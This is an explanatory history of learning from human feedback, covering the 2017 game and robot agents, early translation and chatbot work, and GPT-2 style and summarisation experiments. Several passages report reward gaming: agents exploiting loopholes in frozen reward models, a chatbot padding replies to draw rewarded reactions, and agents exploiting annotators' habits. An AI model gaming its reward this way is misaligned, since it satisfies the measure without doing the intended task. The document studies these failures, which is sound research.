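# When and why learning from human feedback began to work on language models

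## How a model is trained from human comparisons, and what counts as working

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people prefer. People compare two or more of the model's outputs and pick the best one, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the model then trains to produce outputs that the second network scores highly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained game-playing agents and simulated robots this way, with good results on some tasks and poor ones on others. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a small language model, which learned a writing style easily but mostly copied whole sentences when summarising. Results then improved sharply. In *Learning to summarize from human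 feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones, and in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into a model that follows written instructions. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) list GPT-4, Claude and Gemini among the systems that RLHF later helped to produce. The algorithm had changed rather little over those years, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe their method as following the two earlier language papers, which leaves the question of what else had changed to improve the results.

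### Pretraining, base models and size

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Pretraining adjusts the network until it predicts a very large body of text well. The next token in the text serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label anything right or wrong. A model with only this training is called a base model.

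A base model continues text, whether or not the continuation is helpful. Given a question, it may answer or may write more questions, since web pages contain both. Wang and colleagues note that the pretraining objective weights every token equally, regardless of quality, so it doesn't distinguish outputs people like from outputs they dislike. A base model does have a great deal of knowledge and learned patterns of what text is likely to come next, which together make up its pretrained prior.

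A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Radford, Wu and colleagues trained four models of between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). The largest was GPT-2. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). It had 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier model of its type, according to the paper.

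The names GPT-2 and GPT-3 also cover smaller models of the same design. Ziegler and colleagues used a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, and Stiennon and colleagues used GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion. The two summarisers that worked in 2020 were therefore less than twice the size and about nine times the size of the one that copied sentences in 2019, a much smaller jump than "from GPT-2 to GPT-3" suggests. Ouyang and colleagues applied the method at 175 billion parameters only in 2022, alongside models of 1.3 billion and 6 billion.

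The simplest way to make a base model useful is supervised fine-tuning. People write or choose examples of the output they want, and the model trains to predict those examples just as it predicted web text. Ouyang and colleagues had about 13,000 prompts for this step. But Stiennon and colleagues point out that the objective doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, and that it pushes the model towards weak examples as hard as towards good ones. Some behaviour is also hard to demonstrate. A person can recognise a good backflip by a simulated robot without knowing how to control its joints.

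### Collecting comparisons

A comparison is one human judgment of which output is better. In the 2017 experiments, a contractor read a task description of one or two sentences, then watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long. The contractor could prefer either clip, call them equal, or say they couldn't be compared. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people were far more consistent when comparing than when giving numerical scores, and Ziegler and colleagues found the same with text.

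Text takes longer to judge because the labeller (the person paid to judge outputs) has to read the prompt first. Ziegler and colleagues therefore showed labellers four responses to each prompt and asked for the best. Stiennon and colleagues used pairs. Ouyang and colleagues asked for a ranking of four to nine responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave them between 6 and 36 comparisons. These pairs overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them together as if they were independent, the network trained on them overfitted within a single pass through the data. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step stopped the overfitting.

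Researchers also have to decide when to collect comparisons. A reward network trained only on comparisons of the starting model's outputs may be inaccurate on what the model writes after much more training. Christiano and colleagues therefore collected comparisons throughout training. Ziegler and colleagues did the same for summarisation, but often discovered bad labels only after training on them. They recommended collecting comparisons in large batches instead, and Stiennon and colleagues did so.

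### Fitting the reward model

The network that learns from the comparisons is the reward model; some papers call it a preference model. It takes a prompt and an output and returns one number, the reward r. To turn rewards into predictions about people, all these teams used a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, or a close relative of it for choices among more than two options:

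P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If A scores 1 point higher, it predicts that they will choose A 73% of the time. That rises to 88% for a 2-point lead and 95% for a 3-point lead. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

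The reward model is trained to reduce a loss, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. If A scores 2 points higher than B, the loss is about 0.13 when the labeller picks A and about 2.13 when the labeller picks B. In the second case, training pushes the two scores closer together. Over thousands of comparisons, the scores settle where they best predict people's choices. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten was random, which keeps the predicted preference from going above 95%.

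The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 points to every score would not change any prediction, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged 0.

In the 2017 work, both the agent and the reward model began untrained. The later language teams instead built the reward model from a pretrained language model, replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number, because, as Ziegler and colleagues put it, the reward model needs to understand language. Pretraining therefore shapes both the model that generates text and the model that scores it, so a better result from a larger model could come from either.

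### Training the policy

The model in training is called the policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces an output and receives a score for it, and training then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For language models, each round consists of one prompt, one response from the policy, and one score from the reward model for the whole response. The language teams all used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each update small.

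The score that the policy receives is not the bare reward. Write x for the prompt, y for the output, π for the policy and π₀ for the model it started from. The policy then trains on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the term is called the KL penalty. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, and Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for news articles. At that value, an output loses about 0.46 points of reward if the policy makes it a hundred times more likely than the starting model did, and about 1.15 points if the policy makes it a hundred thousand times more likely.

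Penalising the policy for moving away from the starting model has several benefits. The reward model is reliable only on outputs like those it was fitted to, and a policy that moves too far from them can produce text that scores highly but reads badly. Raising the score past the point where people agree that the outputs improve is called over-optimisation. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single answer. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, it also kept the text coherent, since labellers judged only the style. The agents of 2017 started from random behaviour, which was not worth preserving, and their reward included no such penalty.

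The penalty also makes the starting model matter more, because the best policy under it reweights the outputs the starting model would already write. The starting model's coverage is the probability it gives to good outputs. If coverage is poor, the policy must either incur a large penalty or keep producing bad outputs.

Training this way takes a lot of computing resources. Wang and colleagues count four models in memory at once: the policy, a copy of the starting model, the reward model, and a value model that estimates the expected score, against which the actual score is compared. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) rearranged the mathematics so that β times the logarithm of π/π₀ serves as an output's reward. The policy can then fit the comparisons directly through the Bradley–Terry formula, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

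### Four tests of success

The papers don't share a standard for whether the method "works." We can sort their results in hindsight with the following four tests, each harder than the last. The researchers didn't use this scale themselves.

1. The reward test: the score from the learned reward model goes up during training.
2. The starting-model test: people prefer the trained model's outputs to those of the model it started from.
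3. The baseline test: the trained model beats strong simple alternatives, on the quality that people were meant to judge.
4. The transfer test: the model follows instructions outside its training tasks, and does so without losing other abilities.

Passing the reward test shows that the reinforcement learning is functioning and little else, since an over-optimised policy passes it too.

For the starting-model test, the usual measure is a win rate, the share of pairs in which labellers choose the trained model's output over the starting model's, with 50% meaning no change. In games and simulations, the environment's own score, which the agent never sees, can replace human judges. Passing the test means more for a fluent language model than for an agent that began by pressing buttons at random, because the random agent is easier to improve on. Ziegler and colleagues warn about using the same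 labellers for training and evaluation, because a high win rate then shows that the model has fitted those labellers' judgments, but not whether the judgments captured what the researchers cared about.

A trained model should be compared with simple alternatives as well as with the model it started from. For news summaries, a strong baseline is to copy the first three sentences of the article. The 2019 summarisers beat their starting model but lost to this rule. For an instruction follower, the alternatives include the untuned model with a carefully written prompt, and supervised fine-tuning without comparisons. For a game agent, the natural baseline is ordinary reinforcement learning on the true game score. Winning comparisons also doesn't prove that a model has the intended quality, because labellers take shortcuts. Copied sentences are quick to check for accuracy, so a hurried labeller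 may favour them, and a longer summary can win just because it contains more information. Stiennon and colleagues therefore tracked how often labellers agreed with researchers and corrected their comparison for length.

One of the two parts of the transfer test is whether the model loses other abilities. Such a loss is called an alignment tax, and a gain would be an alignment bonus. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) notes that people are less likely to adopt a model if the training makes it worse at things they want. Ouyang and colleagues tried to reduce the tax by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning, which kept training the policy to predict web text while also training it to maximize reward. An agent trained to play one Atari game takes no instructions and cannot attempt the transfer test, so its never having passed is not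 evidence against learning from feedback.

### Four candidate explanations

The four explanations overlap, and more than one could be true. Three are possible causes of the improvement after 2019. The fourth is that there may have been no sudden improvement to explain.

One explanation, the pretrained prior, is that a large base model can already write good summaries and answers but mixes them with everything else it might write, and feedback only selects the good ones. OpenAI described its training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, because the procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. That is a reasonable argument that feedback taught the model little that was new, but it doesn't establish how good the base model had to be first. If the explanation is right, better pretraining should raise sample efficiency, meaning the improvement from a given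 number of comparisons. Feedback should achieve little where the starting model almost never produces a good output. The benefit should not depend on language, so robots that start from pretrained models should show it too.

A narrower candidate is instruction comprehension, the ability to do a task from a description of it, including tasks that did not appear in tuning. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) records that GPT-3 could perform tasks it had not been trained for when given a few examples or none, and that this behaviour was "mostly absent" in GPT-2. If a model can already understand instructions, feedback on some of them may teach it to follow instructions generally. Smaller models should then be able to improve with feedback on a single trained task but still fail the transfer test, and models should start to pass that test at about the size where they begin to manage tasks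 from descriptions. This explanation doesn't cover a model trained only to summarise, because such a model never has to work out what the task is.

Better labels and engineering may also explain the improvement. Ziegler and colleagues reported a mismatch between the quality they wanted and the quality their labellers rewarded. Stiennon and colleagues responded with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback to labellers. They also switched to collecting comparisons in batches and gave the value network its own parameters, so that its early updates could not damage the pretrained policy. The number of comparisons barely changed, from about 60,000 to about 65,000. If this explanation is right, a GPT-2-sized model trained with the later procedure should do well, and a much larger model trained on careless labels should do badly, perhaps because it would learn the labellers'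 shortcuts more thoroughly. Stiennon and colleagues also used larger models, so comparing the two papers cannot show how much each change contributed.

The remaining possibility is that progress was gradual. The other explanations are often described in terms of a capability threshold, a level of ability below which the technique gives little and above which it works, whether the change there is sharp or spread out. Radford and colleagues had already found that performance on tasks a model wasn't trained for rose log-linearly with model size, so each doubling in size added roughly the same amount. If the benefit of feedback behaves likewise, experiments at many sizes should show a steady climb with no flat stretch before it, and models of GPT-2's size should show a smaller version of the same gain. The apparent leap would then come partly from which model sizes researchers reported and how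 they measured success. They published results at a handful of sizes, and a rise from 45% to 55% in the win rate against human-written summaries is a modest improvement, even though it turns a losing record into a winning one.

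## Game-playing agents and simulated robots trained from scratch

By 2017, reinforcement learning worked on many games and simulated robots if a programmer supplied a reward function, a formula that scores the agent's behaviour at every step. Christiano and colleagues wanted to get nearly the same performance by hiding that formula from the agent and using a person's comparisons of the agent's behaviour instead. Each benchmark task still had its formula, so they could also train an ordinary agent with it and measure how much performance was lost by hiding it.

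"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" removed clues to the goal other than the feedback. It blacked out the on-screen score in the Atari games. It also removed the signals that mark the end of an episode, because a robot whose episode stops whenever it falls can learn to stay upright from that alone.

### The 2017 results

The agent kept training while people compared clips of its recent behavior and the reward model was refitted to their answers. The reward model was an ensemble of three small networks, each fitted to a different random sample of the comparisons, and the agent's reward was the average of their outputs. The system showed people the pairs of clips on which the three networks disagreed most, although on some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

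The eight robot tasks ran in the MuJoCo physics simulator and included balancing a pendulum, reaching for a dot and running on one, two or four legs. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. The team also tried synthetic comparisons, in which a program always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of these, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, meaning that it also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward. Human comparisons generally ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful. But each result with human feedback came from a single run, and one of the researchers gave the feedback on two of the tasks, so small differences are unreliable.

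Results were more mixed on the seven Atari games, each of which used 5,500 human comparisons. With synthetic comparisons, the agent matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and BeamRider. It took longer to do so on Seaquest and Qbert, and it never did on Breakout and Space Invaders, though it improved substantially on both. Human comparisons often worked about as well as a synthetic set 40% smaller. On Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. On Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human comparisons beat the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The ordinary agent learned little because an agent exploring at random has trouble passing other cars, while the contractors rewarded any progress towards passing.

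Three of the researchers described the failures more harshly than the paper did. In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, such as Qbert and Breakout. They were probably describing the runs with human comparisons, since the paper reports Breakout scores of 20 to 50 with synthetic ones.

The team also taught robots behaviours for which no reward function existed. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time, and that a reward function the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant flip. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons.

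Learning from human feedback therefore had some success before it was applied to language models. The 2017 team aimed to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning with far less feedback, and on the robot tasks they did. They estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, so reducing the number of comparisons further would soon save little money. On the four tests from the previous section, the robots came close to a demanding baseline, the Atari agents did so on some games, and nobody attempted transfer.

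However, Dario Amodei, one of the researchers, said the results were limited to very simple environments (The Register, *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, 2017). Leike and colleagues added that real-world use would require fewer comparisons per task. Each agent learned only one task, and training for the next task started from scratch. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), treated comparisons as one of five promising kinds of human guidance, which also included high-level goals and records of where people look.

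### Why the comparisons had to continue

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered. Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training hurt performance especially, because the clips then showed almost only random play. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. If people had still been comparing clips, they could have preferred those in which the agent scored.

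In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran a related test. They froze the reward models from their most successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than the originals in any game, even though a fully trained reward model should make learning easier, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The agents over-optimised the reward models, finding loopholes that raised their predicted reward while their true score collapsed. When comparisons continued throughout training, people could mark down such behaviour as it appeared, and the team found no lasting exploitation.

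McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, looked for the cause using synthetic comparisons on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons. Longer training produced a better original agent, but a new agent trained on the resulting reward model did worse. They attribute this to the skilled agent's clips, which show mostly good running, so the reward model learns little about a new agent's clumsy early movements.

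If that is right, an agent that starts from random behaviour needs comparisons covering every stage from there to competence. One that starts out fairly competent needs only those for the last stage, which is a reason to expect pretraining to reduce the feedback needed. Engineering also matters. In a small artificial world of two rooms, McKinney and colleagues found that a single reward network often misled new agents, while the average of five did not.

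### What demonstrations added

Ibarz and colleagues also gave the agent human demonstrations to learn from. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine Atari games. The agent first learned to imitate these recordings, then trained on up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them synthetic. Six of the games came from the 2017 work. The team added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because agents rarely do well in them by exploring alone.

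Without demonstrations, comparisons produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and in Hero extra comparisons didn't help. This is expected because a person can only choose between the clips shown, and if neither contains anything good, the choice gives almost no information about what to do. In the terms used earlier, the starting policy had no coverage of good behaviour.

Adding demonstrations greatly improved performance in all three games and in Qbert, where about 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without them. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, and a fifth of them, usually a single episode, was enough for a significant gain. But they made little difference in most of the other games, and they hurt performance in Enduro because the expert played rather badly.

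Adding about 1,000 comparisons after imitation was enough to beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games. The clearest exception was Private Eye, where comparisons made the imitating agent worse unless the team also added automatic labels ranking the expert's clips above the agent's.

### Which failures came from the feedback

A low score can mean that the comparisons conveyed the goal badly, or that the agent couldn't learn the game even with the correct goal. Training an agent on the true score helps distinguish these causes. The table gives average scores from Ibarz and colleagues for agents trained on comparisons and agents trained on the true score. Both had the expert's demonstrations, and the comparisons were synthetic.

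| Game | Human expert | Agent trained on comparisons | Agent trained on true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

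In five of the nine games, the agent scored lower than the expert even when trained on the true score, so poor feedback cannot explain that part of the gap. In Breakout, Hero and Seaquest, however, the agent earned at least three times as many points when trained on the true score as when trained on comparisons. The comparisons gave it much less feedback, since they covered less than 1% of its experience, while the true score covered all of it.

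The choice of learning algorithm also made a large difference. The 2017 team trained its Atari agents with a version of A3C, which adjusts the policy directly, while Ibarz and colleagues used DQN, which estimates the future reward from each possible action. Without demonstrations, DQN scored higher than A3C on Enduro (1,600 to 0) and Breakout (100 to 20), but lower on BeamRider (3,000 to 10,000). The DQN agents had somewhat more comparisons, but that can't explain why they did better on two games and worse on the third.

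Theory supports the same conclusion. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) proves that when people's choices follow a reward-based formula such as Bradley–Terry, an algorithm can convert learning from preferences into ordinary reinforcement learning with little or no overhead. The resulting reinforcement learning problem may still be very hard.

Training agents from scratch with reinforcement learning was hard in 2018. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) calculated that one of the best algorithms of the time needed about 83 hours of play to reach human level on the median Atari game, though most people pick up such games in minutes. He also described a simulated HalfCheetah robot that was rewarded for forward speed, as intended, but learned to move along on its back. He guessed that it stumbled on falling forward, then on flipping over, and that by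 then wriggling was easier to learn than getting up.

Such a system took a long time to get working. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes how one programmer spent eight months rebuilding the 2017 system, having planned for three. A mistake in scaling the rewards and pixel data delayed the work by a couple of months, during which the reward model's accuracy looked fine. Settings that had seemed to work on the simplest task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, succeeded in only one run out of three.

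One limit of the feedback was that comparisons recorded which clip was better but not by how much. A clip worth 10 points gets the same label against one worth 11 as against one worth 100. Ibarz and colleagues think this contributed to the poor results in Seaquest, where comparisons did not convey how much more valuable it is to bring divers to the surface than to shoot enemies.

Other problems came from the annotators. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator penalised deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain reward by letting the ball past and making an easy hit on the restart. Labelling mistakes mattered less. Annotators mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs, but when the team added errors at that rate to synthetic labels, performance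 fell much only in Montezuma's Revenge. Better instructions to annotators would therefore have helped some of these agents but would not have fixed the exploration problem.

### Learning everything at once

The agent and the reward model began with random weights, so they had none of the knowledge a person brings to watching two clips of Pong, such as what a ball is and that it will bounce. The reward model had to learn both how to interpret the screen and which events people liked, using a few thousand comparisons that each carried about one bit of information. The agent had to learn to interpret the screen and act using a reward signal that kept changing as the reward model did.

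The agents also played far more than people watched. An Atari agent in the 2017 work trained for 50 million steps, which is more than 900 hours of play at 15 steps per second. People saw about five hours of it across 5,500 comparisons. The comparisons conveyed very little about how to play, so the agent had to learn nearly all of that by trial and error.

Ibarz and colleagues recognised that it was wasteful for the policy and the reward model to each learn vision from scratch, so they tried sharing weights between the two, but this made training unstable. They also built the reward model partly from an image network pretrained on CIFAR, a collection of small labelled photographs. This reduced the number of comparisons needed only slightly, and only on a few games.

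This counts against the idea that any pretraining at all makes feedback work. But it is weak evidence about pretraining in general, because features learned from photographs contain no information about how Atari games behave or what players want from them, and the policy gained no new skills. Robots that start from much larger pretrained models, covered in a later section, are a fairer test.

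## Language models before GPT-3

Unlike the agents of 2017, a translation or dialogue model already has some skill before it receives human feedback, so the feedback only has to improve what it writes. Several teams tried this in 2018 and 2019, and OpenAI made the most extensive attempt with GPT-2.

### Translation, dialogue and early summarisers

eBay customers supplied the most feedback, 148,000 star ratings on Spanish translations of 69,412 product titles. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues used these ratings to train a translation model that had already learned from 2.7 million sentence pairs. The translations did not improve significantly. When three bilingual experts re-rated 1,000 of the titles, their scores did not correlate with the customers' (−0.05). Customers may have been rating the product, its photo or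 the purchase. Most titles were also strings of keywords, and even the experts agreed little with one another. The translations did improve when the team used feedback that customers gave unintentionally. When a customer searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the team rewarded the model for using the customer's search words.

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018), 16 university students rated German-to-English translations of TED talks from one to five. Training the translation model with a reward model fitted to these 800 ratings raised its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 27.0 to 28.1. The score reached 28.2 when ratings computed automatically from human translations replaced the students' ratings, so the students' mistakes made almost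 no difference. The reward model also trained on 90,000 automatically scored translations of other text, so the gain did not come from the 800 ratings alone. It was also small compared with the roughly 7 points available from training on human translations of the talks. Using pairwise comparisons of the same translations instead of ratings gave a slightly lower score of 27.8.

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) trained chatbots on 14,232 exchanges with users. Most of the reward came from users' reactions, such as cheerful replies, laughter and longer conversations. The chatbots were pretrained recurrent networks, an older design than GPT-2's. Without a KL penalty, the chatbot asked a question on every turn and padded its replies to the maximum length with phrases such as "where did you say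 to me?" With the penalty, its replies stayed readable and people rated them higher than those of the chatbot trained without it, but a footnote reports that they were rated no higher than the replies of the model before this training. The trained chatbots drew more of the positive reactions that the reward measured, without having better conversations. Users could also vote individual replies up or down, but did so too rarely for the votes to be much use.

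Work on summaries went better. Böhm, Gao and colleagues fitted a reward model to human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles (*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, 2019). The model was a small network on top of BERT, a pretrained language model whose weights they kept fixed. On summaries it hadn't seen, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.51. With the same kind of small network on top of pretrained word vectors instead of BERT, the best version reached 0.35. ROUGE, the usual automatic measure of overlap with a reference summary, stayed below 0.3. This is direct evidence that pretraining helps a reward model learn from few judgments.

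The reward model also improved summarisers. Five readers gave summaries from a system trained with it an average of 2.52 out of 3, against 2.27 for the best competing system. In a second system, replacing a ROUGE reward with the learned one raised the average rating from 1.75 to 2.20. These tests covered only 30 and 20 articles respectively. Both systems used reinforcement learning only to learn which sentences to take from the article, and the second used a separately trained network to rephrase them. Böhm and colleagues therefore showed that a learned reward can teach a system to select sentences, but did not test whether it can teach one to write them.

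### Teaching GPT-2 a style

In the simpler of their two kinds of task, Ziegler and colleagues gave GPT-2 a short excerpt from a book and had it write the next 24 tokens. Labellers saw four continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" or the most "vividly descriptive", depending on the task. The team had first fine-tuned the model on books, so it could already continue a story.

About 5,000 of these four-way comparisons were enough to train a model whose continuations labellers preferred to the starting model's 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Three labellers voted on each of 1,024 excerpts. In one example, three characters walk up to a police counter. In the starting model's continuation, the constable asks if he can help, while in the trained model's he stands up and smiles, obviously pleased to see them.

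Collecting more feedback made no clear difference. The model trained on 5,000 comparisons won 48% of the time on sentiment and 47% on descriptiveness against a model trained on 20,000. Ziegler and colleagues considered even 2,500 comparisons enough for sentiment. Collecting comparisons throughout training didn't help either, although it had been essential for the Atari agents. The likely reason is that a model trained on many books will sometimes write a cheerful sentence without any feedback, so labellers could see good examples from the start. The reward model's task was also easy. Earlier research at OpenAI had found that pretrained language models can learn to recognise sentiment from very few labelled examples.

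The team compared the model trained on human comparisons with one alternative, a model trained with a sentiment classifier for product reviews as its reward. Labellers preferred the first model 77% of the time. The team did not compare it with a model fine-tuned on cheerful passages, which would have been a stronger test of whether human comparisons were needed.

A smaller GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, could also learn from comparisons. In place of human labellers, the team used the review classifier, which always chose the continuation it scored as more positive. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these simulated comparisons, the model's score rose nearly as high as when it trained directly on the classifier's score. However, even direct training left a sizeable gap to the best possible policy at the same distance from the starting model. The gap mostly closed when the team trained for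 longer than the 2 million continuations used in their main experiments, so stopping early may explain some of the shortfall in those experiments.

*GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes an independent attempt to apply the method to GPT-2's music. The attempt failed to improve quality, "perhaps due to too-few ratings."

### Teaching GPT-2 to summarise

Summarising was the harder task. The team used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, which uses each poster's own short summary as the reference. GPT-2 took up to 500 tokens as input and generated up to 75. The table shows the share of articles on which labellers preferred the model trained on 60,000 comparisons to each alternative.

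| Alternative | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then 60,000 comparisons | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written reference summary | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The model beat human-written summaries 96% of the time, which would be an extraordinary result for a model of this size, and Ziegler and colleagues called it worrisome. The model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on news. It was somewhat selective about which sentences it copied. Its summaries began with the article's first three words for 78% of all news articles, but for only 1% of those that opened with a label such as "Winner:". Yet the starting model also skipped such openings, so feedback may not have taught it to do this.

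More feedback did not reliably produce better summaries. On TL;DR, the model trained on 60,000 comparisons beat the one trained on 15,000 in 79% of cases but the one trained on 30,000 in only 40%. On news, the figures were 47% and 62%. The paper claims significant returns to more data on both datasets, relying more on ROUGE than on labellers. But the news model trained on 15,000 comparisons had the best ROUGE score of the three. Results varied a lot between training runs, and the team could not afford to repeat runs with human labellers, so the experiment doesn't show how much the number of comparisons mattered.

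Continuing to collect comparisons seems to have helped with summarising more than with the style tasks, which made summarising more like Atari in this respect. In 64% of cases on TL;DR and 65% on news, labellers preferred the model trained this way to one trained on 60,000 comparisons of the starting model's summaries.

### Why the model copied

One explanation is that copying was the easiest way for this model to be accurate. The instructions told labellers to mark down summaries that contained information not in the text, but did not mention copying. The starting model occasionally copied a sentence, and those summaries were accurate, so training reinforced copying. The next table shows the percentage of summary sentences that do not appear in the source and the number of summaries, out of 30, that the researchers judged accurate. The figures come from the paper and from OpenAI's *Fine-tuning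 GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019).

| Model | New sentences, TL;DR | New sentences, news | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 96% | 92% | 6 | 6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 97% | 84% | 8 | 19 |
| 60,000 comparisons | 29% | 3% | 26 | 29 |
| Supervised, then 60,000 comparisons | 94% | 70% | 11 | 20 |

When GPT-2 used its own words, it often swapped names or merged sentences in ways that changed their meaning. Labellers who cared about accuracy would therefore usually have been right to prefer a copied sentence to one of GPT-2's paraphrases. On this explanation, the copying was partly due to the starting model's limited ability, since it wrote too few accurate paraphrases for feedback to select.

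Labellers also preferred the first three sentences of the text to the reference summary, which a person had written, 97% of the time on TL;DR and 89% on news. GPT-2's poor paraphrasing cannot explain this, because neither option came from a trained model. The researchers disagreed with the labellers, finding the reference summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message. Their second explanation is that labellers wanted to work fast and used copying as a quick check, a shortcut OpenAI described as "if the summary copies, then select it."

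Length may also have contributed. The team cut the summaries shown to labellers to between 55 and 75 tokens, and shortened the copied opening sentences similarly. In the filtered version of TL;DR that researchers used from 2020, reference summaries averaged 27 words. If the original references were similarly short, some labellers may simply have preferred the option with more information.

Ziegler and colleagues also measured how often two people picked the same option out of four, where random choices would agree 25% of the time.

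| Who was compared | Sentiment | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Two labellers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeller | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

The paper's text gives 38% and 46% as the rates of agreement between researchers and labellers, but its table lists them as agreement between pairs of labellers. Agreement was low either way. The researchers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, so the tasks were hard to judge even for people trying to be consistent.

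Disagreement between labellers doesn't explain the failure by itself, because they agreed even less on sentiment than on TL;DR, and training on sentiment worked very well. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but when many labellers share a shortcut, the reward model learns it as if it were part of the task. The table fits this account, since labellers agreed more with each other than with the researchers on TL;DR, while the reverse was true on sentiment. The researchers' figures come from only 100 queries per task and have margins of about 5 points, so this evidence is only suggestive.

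The way the team collected comparisons made the shortcut hard to catch. Because the model kept changing during training, Scale AI, the company that hired the labellers, had to return each judgment in about 30 minutes. It tested labellers by mixing in questions with known answers, but this often caught poor labelling too late. Before it used comparisons, the team had tried scores from 1 to 10, but found that labellers' standards drifted as the model improved, and that a labeller could pass the quality checks by giving nearly everything a 7 or an 8. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that data quality was the limiting factor in their experiments.

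### Whether a larger model would have fixed it

GPT-2 passed the starting-model test on both style and summaries. It also beat the only alternative the team tried on style, but it failed the baseline test on summaries. The transfer test did not apply to these single-task models.

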